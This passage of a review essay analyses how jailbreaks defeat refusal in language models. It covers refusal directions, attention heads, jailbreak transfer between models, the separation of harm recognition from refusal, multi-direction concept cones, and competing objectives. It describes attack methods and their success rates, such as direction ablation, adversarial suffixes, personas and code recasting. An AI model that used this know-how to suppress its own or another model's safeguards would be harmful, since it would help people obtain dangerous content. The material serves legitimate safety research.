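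For now, the evidence is stronger for a shared component than for separate routes, because Ball and colleagues intervened on the shared component and compared the result with that of a random vector. The probe evidence for separate routes is mainly that the probes fail to transfer, which could have several causes.

### Which components the attacks change

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that jailbreaks differ. It covers seven attacks on Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama-3 8B, and Vicuna 7B and 13B, combining probes with an analysis of every attention head and MLP layer.

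The probes used by He and colleagues distinguished harmful from harmless requests, with close to 99% accuracy in Llama-2 7B from about the tenth layer upwards. In roughly the first ten layers, the probes classified most jailbreaks as harmless, which He and colleagues interpret as a common core of deception. This is weak evidence for a common core, because the probes are least reliable in those layers. In the last layers, nested fiction and requests recast as other tasks were still classified as harmless, while templates refined by an evolutionary search and prompts repeatedly rewritten by another model were classified as harmful.

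He and colleagues calculated how much each component directly raises the score of a refusing word such as "Sorry" relative to an agreeing word such as "Sure". Two attention heads stood out in Llama-2 7B. One in layer 21 promotes refusal on harmful requests, and one in layer 26 promotes agreement on harmless ones. The next table gives their activity under each attack, where 1 is the refusal head's normal level on harmful requests and the agreement head's normal level on harmless ones.

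| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Adversarial suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Repeated rewriting by another model | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Nested fiction | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Request recast as another task (ReNeLLM) | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Request recast as another task (CodeChameleon) | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| Template from an automated search (GPTFuzz) | 0.28 | 0.07 |
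| Template from an automated search (AutoDAN) | 0.76 | 0.02 |

The attacks affect refusal and agreement in three different ways in He et al.'s measurements, although the paper concludes that all of them suppress refusal and strengthen agreement. Nested fiction and recast requests do both. Suffixes and repeated rewriting activate the agreement head but leave the refusal head at full strength. The searched templates weaken the refusal head but barely affect the agreement head. The pattern also depends on the model. The ReNeLLM attack cut the refusal head to 0.38 in Llama-2 7B but left it at 1.00 in Vicuna 7B, a fine-tuned Llama-2 in which the same heads matter.

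The suffix result seems to contradict Arditi and colleagues, who found that a suffix sharply reduced the output of the heads that write the refusal direction, but they studied eight heads in another model and measured projection onto the refusal direction rather than the score of particular words. The method of He and colleagues also counts only a head's direct effect on the next word, so it misses earlier heads that act through later ones. He and colleagues calculated these contributions without ablating the heads, so the figures don't show that a change in either head causes the jailbreak.

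In all five models, attacks that shifted the two heads more also tended to score as more harmless on the probes (correlations from 0.64 to 0.79). Some of this agreement may come from the method, which derived the "Sorry" and "Sure" words by translating the probes' own direction into vocabulary.

In some of the successful attacks, the model first refused and then answered. In one such case, an evolved template in Llama-2 7B, the refusal head was active over the first few words and became inactive as the model began to comply, so the refusal signal was lost rather than overridden.

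### Why jailbreaks transfer between models

A jailbreak written for one model often works on another, which might suggest a common mechanism. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2026) studied this transfer in *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, using 33 attacks on 20 open models. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer the more strongly it worked on the first model and the more similarly the two models represented ordinary requests.

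An earlier version, *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (2025), measured similarity by running 10,000 harmless instructions through each model and finding the 100 nearest neighbours of each instruction in the model's activations. The similarity of two models is the number of neighbour pairs they share, divided by the number that appear in either model. No pair of very similar models had poor jailbreak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs had good transfer.

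They also tested whether similarity causes jailbreaks to transfer, by training one model to imitate another's answers to harmless instructions. To preserve the imitating model's safeguards, they added its own refusals of harmful requests to the training data. Training Qwen2.5 14B to imitate Gemma-2 27B raised its similarity to Gemma from 0.28 to 0.42, and jailbreaks that worked on the retrained Qwen then worked better on Gemma. The same happened with two other pairs. The training may have changed more than similarity, but it included none of the imitated model's responses to harmful requests.

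Shared representations may not fully explain transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* proposes that text jailbreaks transfer readily because every model receives them as the same kind of input, while attacks on internal representations transfer only between models with matching geometry. That would be consistent with the dissimilar pairs that still show good transfer.

Transfer between models doesn't show that different attacks are similar, though, since a persona could work the same way in ten models and still have nothing in common with a suffix. Angell and colleagues found that persona jailbreaks transferred far more often than requests written in cipher. They suggest that personas exploit representations that models share, while ciphers depend on quirks of a particular model. If so, encoded requests are a likely place to find jailbreaks without the common trace,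 but Ball and colleagues left the standard encodings out of their tests.

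## Can a model recognise a request as harmful and still comply?

A low projection onto the refusal direction can't show whether a jailbreak kept the model from recognising the harm or only stopped it from refusing. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish these two cases in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

### Reading harm and refusal at different tokens

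They started from an observation about the chat template. When they left out the assistant-start tokens, the models refused fewer harmful requests: 85% instead of 100% in Llama-2, 81% instead of 98% in Qwen2, and 59% instead of 96% in Llama-3. This suggests that much of the refusal forms at those tokens, after the model has read the request. (A prompt with half its template missing is also an unfamiliar input, which could weaken refusal by itself.)

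So they compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last assistant-start token. The informative cases are those where harm and refusal come apart, such as harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Llama-3, for instance, refused to explain how to sever one's employment with a company. For each activation h, they calculated:

score = cos(h, average refused harmful request) − cos(h, average answered harmless request)

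At the last token of the request, harmful requests mostly scored above zero even when the model answered them, and harmless requests mostly scored below zero even when it refused them. At the last token marking the start of the assistant's turn, requests mostly scored above zero if the model was about to refuse them and below zero if it was about to answer, whether or not they were harmful.

The harmfulness direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones, both taken at the last token of the request. In Llama-2 its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1.

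That low similarity is weak evidence for two separate features, because changing how a researcher reads the activations can produce a very different direction. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, extracted harm directions from the same prompts at the same layer, once from the last token and once from the highest value that each entry of the vector reached anywhere in the prompt. In four small chat models, the two directions were on average 73° apart, although both separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. Kwon also withdrew a claim that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. The claim had rested on a similarity of about 0.1, which turned out to come largely from harmless requests that sounded alarming.

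### A test in which more harm should mean "yes"

Zhao and colleagues' better evidence is causal: steering a model along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make it refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time at its best layer and the refusal direction 100%, so refusal alone can't distinguish the two. The researchers therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. If steering makes the model judge a request as more harmful, its answers should shift toward "Certainly".

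With harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction didn't. The results were similar in Qwen2 and Llama-3, though the question had to be worded to suit each model because small models sometimes answered the original request instead.

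The comparison is slightly uneven because Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token, including the assistant-start tokens. The opposite effects could therefore come partly from where they intervened. They added the refusal direction to every token because it had almost no effect when added to the request alone. Comparing the two directions at the same tokens is arguably fairer, and there only the harmfulness direction noticeably changes the model's judgement of harm.

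Subtracting the refusal direction from harmless requests also tended to produce "Certainly", which would literally mean that the model now considered them harmful. More likely, the direction affects whether the reply opens with an agreeable or a declining word, whatever the question.

Harmfulness may not be a single direction either. Zhao and colleagues built a separate harmfulness direction for each category of harm. Subtracting the direction for hate, harassment and violence made Qwen2 judge every request in that category harmless. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning made it judge only 32% of those same requests harmless, and subtracting the average direction over all categories raised that to 52%. Refusal directions were much more alike across categories.

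### Harm that survives the jailbreak

Zhao and colleagues then applied both scores to successful jailbreaks of three kinds: adversarial suffixes, rewrites that use persuasion techniques, and prompt templates into which an attacker inserts the request. The table gives the share of these prompts that still scored as harmful, averaged over layers.

| Jailbreak | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
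| Adversarial suffix | 100% | 91% | 100% |
| Persuasion | 42% | 65% | 75% |
| Prompt template | 100% | 100% | 54% |

The detection figures may be slightly high, because the harmful average used here included some harmful requests that the models had answered, which improved detection. Suffixes and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, so in most of these cases the model detected the harm but the refusal signal was low. For suffixes, this agrees with Arditi and colleagues, who found that the signal stays on the request but little of it reaches the start of the reply. The results for persuasion are more mixed. Persuasion rewrites the request, often as something educational or defensive, and some rewrites scored as harmless.

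Recognition also persists after more drastic changes. In models whose refusal direction had been removed from their weights, Llorente-Saguer could separate harmful from harmless requests about as well as in the original chat models. AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, changed by at most 0.003. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer harmful requests, the harm score at the end of the request hardly changed.

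Prefilling is the clearest case, because it leaves the request's activations unchanged. In the four small models that Kwon tested, the requests that the model answered after a prefill averaged between 0.91 and 0.98 on a harm probe that runs from 0 to 1. Harmless requests averaged about 0.06 in the one model for which Kwon gives the figure. With a weaker prefill, however, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 41 requests and answered 29, and the probe predicted which ones it refused with an AUROC of up to 0.72. The sample is small, but it suggests that recognising harm makes refusal more likely without guaranteeing it.

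How closely recognition and refusal are linked seems to depend on the model. In Zhao and colleagues' steering experiments, the harmfulness direction caused far less refusal in Llama-2 and Qwen2 than in Llama-3. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite with ambiguous requests. Strengthening recognition of harm usually led to refusal in Qwen2.5 and Mistral but rarely in Llama-3.1.

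A model may also represent much more about right and wrong than its refusals depend on. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped increasingly large sets of moral features between 42 matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3 7B. As the sets grew, the model's moral judgements depended on more of the swapped features, but the effect on refusal levelled off at about that of a single harm direction. Less direct tests in other models gave varied results. Refusal in Llama-3.1 appeared to use broader moral content, and in GPT-OSS, a reasoning model, the chain of thought could contain reasoning for or against refusing.

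### Three jailbreaks, measured twice

*HARC* measured the harm and refusal signals both while the model read the prompt and while it wrote its answer. It took the prompt directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, at the same two tokens as Zhao and colleagues. For answers, it averaged activations over the first 32 tokens. The answer harm direction runs from harmless answers to harmful ones, and the answer refusal direction runs from the same harmful answers to refusals. The harmful answers came from a model with its refusal direction ablated.

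These are the results for Llama-3.1 8B at layer 27 of 32, where the harmfulness and refusal directions are well separated. (At layer 12 they nearly merge.)

| Prompt | Harm signal, reading | Refusal signal, reading | Harm signal, answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| Persona | High | Low | High |
| Automated rewriting | Below zero | Active | High |
| Request recast as code | Low | Low | Moderate |

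For the persona pattern, *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* offers more direct evidence from interventions.

The harm signal was back in all three cases once the model was answering. By then the model was also processing its own openly harmful answer, so the signal's return doesn't show that the model had registered the harm all along. HARC also plotted each kind of prompt at the answer token where its signal peaked, which makes the recovery look stronger than it would at a typical token. According to HARC, the signal returns too late to change an answer already under way, which is consistent with Kwon's finding that a harm signal added late in a reply rarely restores refusal.

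The refusal signal during answers is harder to interpret because it was high for the persona and rewriting jailbreaks, even though the models were complying. The direction points from harmful answers towards refusals, so compliant answers should be near its low end. The signal may reflect something that harmful answers and refusals have in common, such as talk about danger.

### Is refusal really overridden in the rewriting attack?

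*HARC* lists among its main findings that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model reads the prompt, but its rewriting result contradicts this. The result does fit the abstract's weaker claim that attacks suppress one direction or the other. If the measurement means what it appears to mean, the rewriting result is the clearest case so far of an overridden refusal signal.

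However, a projection at one late layer is weak evidence for that conclusion. Layer 27 of 32 is in the last fifth of the model, which Arditi and colleagues excluded because a direction there may represent only the words the model is about to produce. HARC reports that each attack's pattern holds across the layers where the directions separate, but for the rewriting attack it describes the pattern across layers only for the harm signal, which was negative at nearly every layer.

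An active signal may also be too weak to cause refusal. In the toy model from the ablation example, a harmful request had a projection of 7 and the average harmless request had 1.4. If a rewritten request had a projection of 4, its signal would count as active, but the model might need 5 to refuse. The jailbreak would then have worked by lowering the signal, as the strong account predicts. HARC plots only successful jailbreaks, so it can't show whether failed rewrites had a stronger refusal signal. It also didn't test whether refusal returned when the signal was restored to its level for the plain request.

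The refusal measurement is probably the more reliable of the two. HARC measures refusal at an assistant-start token that is identical in every prompt, but measures harm at the last token of the user's message, which varies with the attack. Kwon found that in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the projection onto a harm direction at the start of the reply depended on the words at that position as well as the harm in the request. The projection was 2.80 with no attack, 0.22 with a prefilled opening, and −0.82 when Kwon forced the reply to begin with an unrelated, harmless phrase.

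The results are less clear for Qwen2.5 7B. The persona and rewriting prompts both had moderate to high projections onto the harm and refusal directions, so neither attack clearly removed the refusal signal. HARC also reports a negative harm signal for rewriting in Qwen, but that comes from a separate analysis using raw cosine similarity. If the Qwen projections are right, models may often comply while some refusal signal is present, but the projections are also consistent with both attacks merely weakening that signal. The rewriting attack is therefore a good candidate for an overridden signal, but this has not yet been established.

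### Training both signals to rise

*HARC* takes its name from a repair that fine-tunes the model so that harmful requests activate both directions. On each harmful request, training minimises this penalty:

penalty = max(0, 0.5 − harm) + max(0, 0.5 − refusal)

Here "harm" and "refusal" are the cosine similarities between the activations and each of the two directions. The penalty is zero once both reach 0.5. On harmless requests, the method instead penalises any positive similarity. It also applies the same penalties to answer tokens, trains the model to write refusals to harmful requests, and penalises changes to the model's predictions on harmless ones.

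Across four attacks, the average score fell from 0.430 to 0.092 in Llama-3.1 8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 in Qwen2.5 7B, about a 4.7-fold drop in each. The score is the average of a judge's ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. HARC calls it an attack success rate, but a score of 0.092 doesn't mean that 9% of attempts succeeded.

HARC also trained versions with some of the terms removed. The next table gives their average scores on three of the attacks, and how often the Llama model refused harmless requests that sound harmful.

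| Training | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Harmless requests refused (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.492 | 0.631 | 11% |
| Written refusals only | 0.180 | 0.312 | 24% |
| Written refusals, harmless predictions preserved | 0.233 | 0.400 | 7% |
| Full method | 0.120 | 0.173 | 4% |

Written refusals alone account for most of the improvement, but they also lead to many more refusals of harmless requests. Adding the direction terms to the version in the third row roughly halved the attack scores and reduced needless refusals.

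This is useful as a defence, but it can't show that a broken link between harm and refusal caused the original jailbreaks. HARC describes the method as coupling the two signals, but the penalty adds two separate terms. It rewards the model for raising both signals without making one depend on the other. For the rewriting attack, written refusals alone reduced the score in Llama from 0.470 to 0.047, slightly lower than the full method's 0.060. The persona jailbreak would be the most natural test of a repaired link, but HARC reports only that its activations moved towards those of plain harmful requests, not whether the repaired model refused it.

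### When harm never registers

The repair helped least with requests recast as code. In Llama their score fell only from 0.350 to 0.290, and code was also the most successful of the four attacks on repaired models with over 70 billion parameters. This would be expected if the model doesn't detect the harm while reading the request, because the repair would then have little signal to strengthen. Training on the answer tokens alone lowered the score further, to 0.220, perhaps because the harm is easier to detect once the model starts writing. That difference comes from single training runs and 100 prompts, so it may not replicate.

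Some of the persuasive rewrites that Zhao and colleagues tested look similar. Redefining words in context may be another case. Yona, Sarid and colleagues (2025) found in *In-Context Representation Hijacking* that when a prompt gives a harmless word a harmful meaning, that meaning emerges in Llama-3 8B only after the layer where the refusal direction is most effective.

In all these cases, however, the measurement may be at fault. Kwon's harm probe averaged 0.97 on requests from AdvBench, the collection that supplied its training examples, but only 0.49 on harmful requests worded differently. Zhao and colleagues had the same problem when they used their harm score to detect unsafe text. With Qwen2, the score caught 22% of the sexual content in a moderation data set. After they added a few examples of sexual content to the harmful average, it caught 94%. The model had not changed, so the first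 version of the score had missed information that was already there.

The data sets can also mislead in the opposite way. Llorente-Saguer found that every AdvBench request ended in punctuation, while almost none of the everyday instructions in Alpaca did, so final punctuation alone separated the two sets almost perfectly. A direction taken from the last token of the request is especially likely to pick up this difference. Punctuation can't easily explain why steering changed the models' answers about harm in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, but it could distort individual projections.

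A more direct test would be to build a harm direction from harmful and harmless requests that are all written as code. If that direction separated new harmful examples from harmless ones, the model would represent the harm after all, in a form that a direction built from plain requests doesn't capture.

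## Would several refusal directions explain what one does not?

In the rewriting attack that HARC measured, the model complied while its refusal signal seemed to be active. A defender of the strong account can reply that HARC measured one refusal direction while the attack lowered the signal along another. The main reply to critics of the single-direction account is that it describes the right kind of mechanism but includes too few directions.

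### Regions full of refusal directions

The best-known evidence for this reply comes from Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They started from a random vector, rather than a difference of averages, and adjusted it step by step until it had much the same effects that Arditi and colleagues had selected for. Ablating a vector found this way worked about as well as ablating the usual difference of averages, with attack success rates in Llama-3 8B of 80.3% and 79.7% respectively.

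They then searched for whole regions in which every direction affects refusal, which they call concept cones. A cone starts from a few vectors of length one at right angles to each other, b₁ to bₙ, and contains every combination of them without negative weights:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, where no λ is negative and at least one is above zero

With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. The definition rules out negative weights because a reversed refusal direction would work against refusal.

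Wollschläger and colleagues tested seven models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama-3 families. They drew 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. Every model had cones of up to five dimensions, but the weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as its dimension grew. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, perhaps because their residual streams are wider (5,120 numbers in the 14B model, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5B).

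Ablating each direction in the cones on its own reduced refusal. If a model had five refusal mechanisms that could back each other up, it would have kept refusing. So either refusal needs all of the directions, or ablating one also weakens the rest.

### A stricter test of independence

Two directions at right angles are not necessarily independent. Ablating one leaves the projection onto the other unchanged at that point, but can change it in later layers. For example, if an activation is (4, 6), with direction r along the first number and v along the second, ablating v gives (4, 0) and leaves the projection onto r at 4. If the next layer adds half of the second number to the first, the projection onto r stays at 4, whereas it would have risen to 7 without the ablation.

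Wollschläger and colleagues found this in real models. They built a refusal direction at right angles to the usual one, and ablating either direction reduced the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter standard called representational independence. Two directions meet it if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer examined.

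Their search found several directions that approximately met this standard and still affected refusal, though each new one tended to have less effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating these directions together worked better with each one added, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the usual refusal direction. Ablating several of the usual directions, taken from different layers, did not produce a similar improvement.

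This is good evidence that several directions contribute to refusal. It is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms, because two directions could leave each other unchanged and still feed the same later computation. The researchers also used the same target answers and refusals to search for every direction, and they had produced those targets by ablating or adding the usual refusal direction. They acknowledge that shared targets may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

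Prompt suffixes designed to suppress one of these extra directions did so, and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction. This doesn't show that other jailbreaks also suppress it.

### Does refusal need more than one direction?

A model may have many directions that can control refusal, even if one is enough. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested this in Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B by adding or ablating sets of one, two, three and five directions. One direction achieved nearly all of the effect on refusals of harmful requests. Directions from different extraction methods worked comparably well, with all three methods succeeding in Qwen and two of the three in Llama.

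Ablating the safety directions did little, however, when an instruction told the models to refuse every request. Wang and colleagues then extracted directions from examples of instructed refusal, but ablating even five of those was ineffective in Llama and made Qwen's answers incoherent. They used only two models and 50 requests per test, but the results suggest that a model can refuse in ways that the usual refusal direction doesn't control.

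That may be part of why ablation worked less well on Llama-2 with its default system prompt. The comparison is loose, though, because one direction was still enough in Wang and colleagues' models when the instruction covered only harmful requests.

Needless refusals may also involve more dimensions. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found that capturing 80% of the variance in activations takes substantially more dimensions when a model refuses harmless requests than when it refuses harmful ones. But variance measures how much the activations differ from one another, so the harmless requests may just have been more varied.

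Some informal evidence suggests that newer models need several directions even for harmful requests. An experiment posted on a research forum derived 12 refusal directions from about 1,200 harmful requests grouped by topic. Ablating one direction was not enough in the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen3, a family of reasoning models, but ablating several was. According to the post, single-direction ablation can also have a 0% success rate in Llama 3.2 3B.

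The experiment left the first three layers and the token embeddings unedited, so they could still write the direction into the residual stream. The paper reports no comparison with equally large sets of random directions, and its check for general damage used only 100 test questions. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) describes a faster way to find such sets of directions in Qwen models, but Winninger says more work is needed on how the sets found by different methods relate. Young points out that refusal can also survive ablation for reasons other than extra directions, such as a model's architecture, later layers that compensate, or a poorly estimated direction.

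### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for reasons other than harm. A request may be incomplete, need an ability the model lacks, or treat the model as a person. Joad and colleagues studied 11 categories of refusal, including these, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B. For each category, they contrasted 32 requests that the model should decline with 32 harmless ones.

In Gemma, the refusal directions for two categories typically had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. The directions for hate speech and help with crime were much closer, at 0.92, while those for incomplete requests and needless refusals were almost at right angles. Directions built from different samples of the same category had average similarities above 0.95, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories.

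The directions nevertheless had similar effects when Joad and colleagues used them for steering. The table gives results for three of them in Gemma. Each cell lists the share of harmful requests refused, then the share of harmless requests refused.

| Direction | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crime | 98% / 66% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Treating the model as a person | 95% / 38% | 100% / 66% | 100% / 97% |
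| Incomplete requests | 92% / 38% | 94% / 47% | 98% / 88% |

At the highest strength the model refuses nearly everything, so results can't differ much between directions. The middle column shows large differences, but these may only mean that some directions need a higher strength to have the same effect. The crime direction at strength 30 gives almost the same result as the person direction at strength 60. That supports the paper's claim that the directions share one trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones.

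The direction did affect the reasons the model gave. When steered with the person direction, Gemma always attributed its refusals to its limits as an AI. With the direction for inappropriate topics, it always cited safety or ethics.

The ablation results are harder to interpret because the paper's main table and appendix conflict. According to the main table, ablating a direction built from a mixture of all 11 categories turned 70% to 87% of refusals into answers, while ablating most single-category directions turned far fewer. In the appendix, those high figures belong to other ways of choosing prompts, and the mixed directions average only 35% to 46%, depending on the model.

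Each of the high figures still came from ablating a single direction. In Qwen, ablating one direction built from the WildGuard data set removed 12.5% of refusals, while ablating another, built from the same data set but with prompts selected differently, removed 87%. So when ablating one direction fails, the cause may be a bad estimate of that direction rather than the presence of others.

In another test, ablating a safety direction in Gemma eliminated refusals of requests involving hate speech, crime and inappropriate topics. However, refusal rates remained at 34% to 45% for requests that were incomplete, unanswerable, beyond the model's abilities or addressed to it as a person. These refusals seem to depend on something other than that direction, but that does little to explain jailbreaks, which target refusals of harmful requests.

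### Shared and specific features

To explain why such different directions have such similar effects, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a long list:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + a constant

Each d is one feature's direction, and each z is how strongly that feature is active. For any given token, almost all the z values are zero, so the representation is sparse. Researchers can look at which texts activate a feature and guess what it represents.

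The autoencoders for Gemma had 16,384 features per layer. For each category, Joad and colleagues ranked the features by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on answered harmless ones, and kept the top 1,000. In layer 20, all 11 lists shared 893 features. The rest were specific to some categories, such as features for requests to transcribe audio. Steering with the average of a category's top ten features also increased refusal, while random features had much weaker effects.

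They conclude that a shared core of features controls whether the model refuses, while the specific features shape how it refuses. This fits the steering results well, because if every category's direction contains the same core, adding any one of those directions strengthens it.

However, the count of 893 probably overstates the size of the core. Few features are active on any one token, so the number that distinguish refused requests from answered ones may be far below 1,000. Features with tied scores would then fill the remaining places in each list, and the same ones could appear in every list. A smaller core would explain the steering results just as well. Either way, this explanation is closer to the single-direction account, because refusal again depends on something that all the directions share.

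### Harm, reasons or grammar?

Arditi and colleagues suggested that their direction might represent harm or danger. Joad and colleagues argue that their directions mainly track the reason for refusing. To test this, they rewrote the prompts used to derive a direction, keeping the topic but inviting a different kind of refusal, and then steered Gemma with the new direction. In the most successful case, refusals that cited the model's limits rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three other rewrites changed the reason in only four to seven more cases, and two had no such effect. The reason for refusing seems to be part of what the directions represent, but the evidence that it is the main part is modest.

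Another forum post claims that the refusal direction is mostly about grammar. Its author wrote 20 sets of four sentences: a harmful command, a harmless command, a harmful statement and a harmless statement. In nine models with 82 million to 8 billion parameters, whether a sentence was a command or a statement accounted for far more of the variation in its projection onto the refusal direction than whether it was harmful (partial η² of 0.64 against 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1).

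But this experiment used a different direction from the one Arditi and colleagues found. It came from 15 pairs of stock phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", and the post doesn't show that adding or ablating it changes refusal. The author also averaged activations over the whole sentence, where grammar is likely to matter more than at the assistant-start tokens.

A second direction, built from pairs of harmful and harmless commands, still responded mainly to grammar. The author extracted it with principal component analysis, which normally subtracts the average difference before looking for variation. If it did so here, it removed much of what the harmful commands had in common, which would weaken the result. Kwon found that refusal follows harmful content much more closely than alarming wording, though that contrast differs from the one between commands and statements. The grammar result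 gives a good reason to match the form of harmful and harmless prompts, but it doesn't show that the usual refusal direction represents grammar.

### What the extra directions add

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) come closest to explaining how a prompt acts through several directions. They trained Llama-3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks and extracted the main directions along which training had shifted its activations. The dominant direction predicted refusal. Smaller ones responded to features such as role-play and hypothetical stories, and could strengthen or weaken the dominant one. In one hand-written example, a direction that responded to hypothetical framing contributed −0.11 to the dominant direction in a later layer, while one that responded partly to the harmful topic contributed 0.52.

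This at least describes how the wording of a prompt can lead to refusal. However, the model acquired these shifts while learning to resist jailbreaks, so they may do little to explain why jailbreaks worked on the original model. The smaller directions here also act through a dominant one, so they are closer to several inputs to a single refusal signal than to several refusal signals.

Extra directions can explain why refusal sometimes survives the removal of one, but they explain much less about jailbreaks. If each of several directions can cause refusal by itself, a successful jailbreak has to lower activation along all of them, and identifying the directions doesn't explain how a persona or a request written as code does that. If refusal needs all of them at once, lowering activation along any one would be enough, but we would still need to explain which one each jailbreak affects and how.

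Allowing more refusal directions also makes the account harder to refute. In the extreme case, a researcher could subtract a model's activations on the jailbroken version of a request from its activations on the plain version, and call the difference a refusal direction. The jailbreak would then lower the projection onto that direction by construction.

To test this fairly, a researcher would choose the directions in advance, using only plain requests, and then restore what the jailbreak removed along each, as in the earlier test with one direction. If the model still complied, that would count against the several-direction explanation for that jailbreak. If it refused, the researcher would need to compare the result with that of restoring the same number of random directions, because restoring more directions brings back more of the plain request's activation whatever those directions represent.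 With as many directions as the activation vector has numbers, the test would copy the plain request's entire activation into the jailbroken run.

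## Do jailbreaks work by setting a model's aims against each other?

Adding more refusal directions still doesn't account for whatever pushes a model towards answering. Training also teaches a model to follow instructions and continue text, and a jailbreak might strengthen those tendencies while leaving refusal unchanged. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed this explanation, which they called competing objectives, in *Jailbroken* (2023), a year before Arditi and colleagues described the refusal direction.

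### The competing-objectives hypothesis

Developers train a chat model to predict text, to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These goals usually agree, but a prompt can bring them into conflict by forcing a choice between answering a harmful request and giving a reply that training for the first two goals heavily penalises.

One example is a prompt that asks the model to open its reply in an agreeable way. Wei and colleagues argue that the model writes the opening because the instruction is harmless in itself and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions. They argue that it then continues with an answer because refusals rarely follow such openings in ordinary text.

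They argue that larger models won't solve this, because the conflict is part of the training objective. They point to InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. In simplified form, its training maximised:

score = reward for preferred answers − penalty for drifting from the base model − penalty for predicting ordinary text worse

Training to refuse affects the first term, while the other two favour whatever the base model would have written.

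Wei and colleagues tested the hypothesis on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, using 32 harmful requests and labelling every answer by hand. Telling GPT-4 to open its answer agreeably worked on 22% of requests, while telling it to open with a neutral greeting worked on 6%, a difference of only five requests. Neither version worked on Claude. The evidence is better for prompts that rule out the usual language of refusals. These worked on 25% of requests in GPT-4 and 16% in Claude, but on none in either model when the rules were reversed.

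Their strongest attacks reached a 94% success rate on GPT-4, but this isn't evidence for competing objectives alone, because the attacks also relied on a second proposed cause, mismatched generalisation. This occurs when a model can understand inputs, such as encoded text, that its safety training never covered. It is close to what we have called unregistered harm.

None of this evidence identifies an internal mechanism. Wei and colleagues saw only the models' outputs, and they describe their evidence as indirect. A required opening could also work by lowering the refusal signal, as the strong account predicts. Objectives are used during training, and a finished model has only the components that training produced. An internal version of the hypothesis therefore has to specify which components promote refusing and which promote answering.

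### Weak refusal or strong continuation?

Suppose a model gives a refusing opening a score of R and an answering opening a score of C. Language models turn scores into probabilities by exponentiating them, so if these are the only two options:

odds of refusing = e^(R − C)

Suppose a plain harmful request has R = 7 and C = 3. R − C is 4, so the odds of refusing are e⁴, or about 55 to 1. One jailbreak lowers R to 2, and another raises C to 8. In both cases R − C is −1, and the model answers about 73% of the time.

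The refusal signal is unchanged in the second jailbreak, though it could be called too weak in both. Competition is a separate explanation only if strengthening continuation changes the outcome while the refusal signal stays fixed. The two effects may be harder to separate in real models, since one component could strengthen continuation and weaken the refusal signal at once.

### Heads that support refusal or continuation

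In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for competing attention heads in Llama-2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They compared two prompts that each contained a harmful request and a phrase inviting the model to continue. Only the position of the phrase differed, but the models answered one version much more often than the other. Both prompts used the same words, so the request can't explain the difference.

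To find the heads responsible, they used path patching. This is a form of activation patching that swaps one component's output between two runs while holding the other components fixed. They measured the effect with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-word probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Each head's score is:

score = D(refused, jailbroken) − D(refused, patched)

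If the jailbroken run diverges from the refused run by 5, and swapping one head reduces this to 3, the head scores 2. A high score means the head accounts for much of the difference between the prompts.

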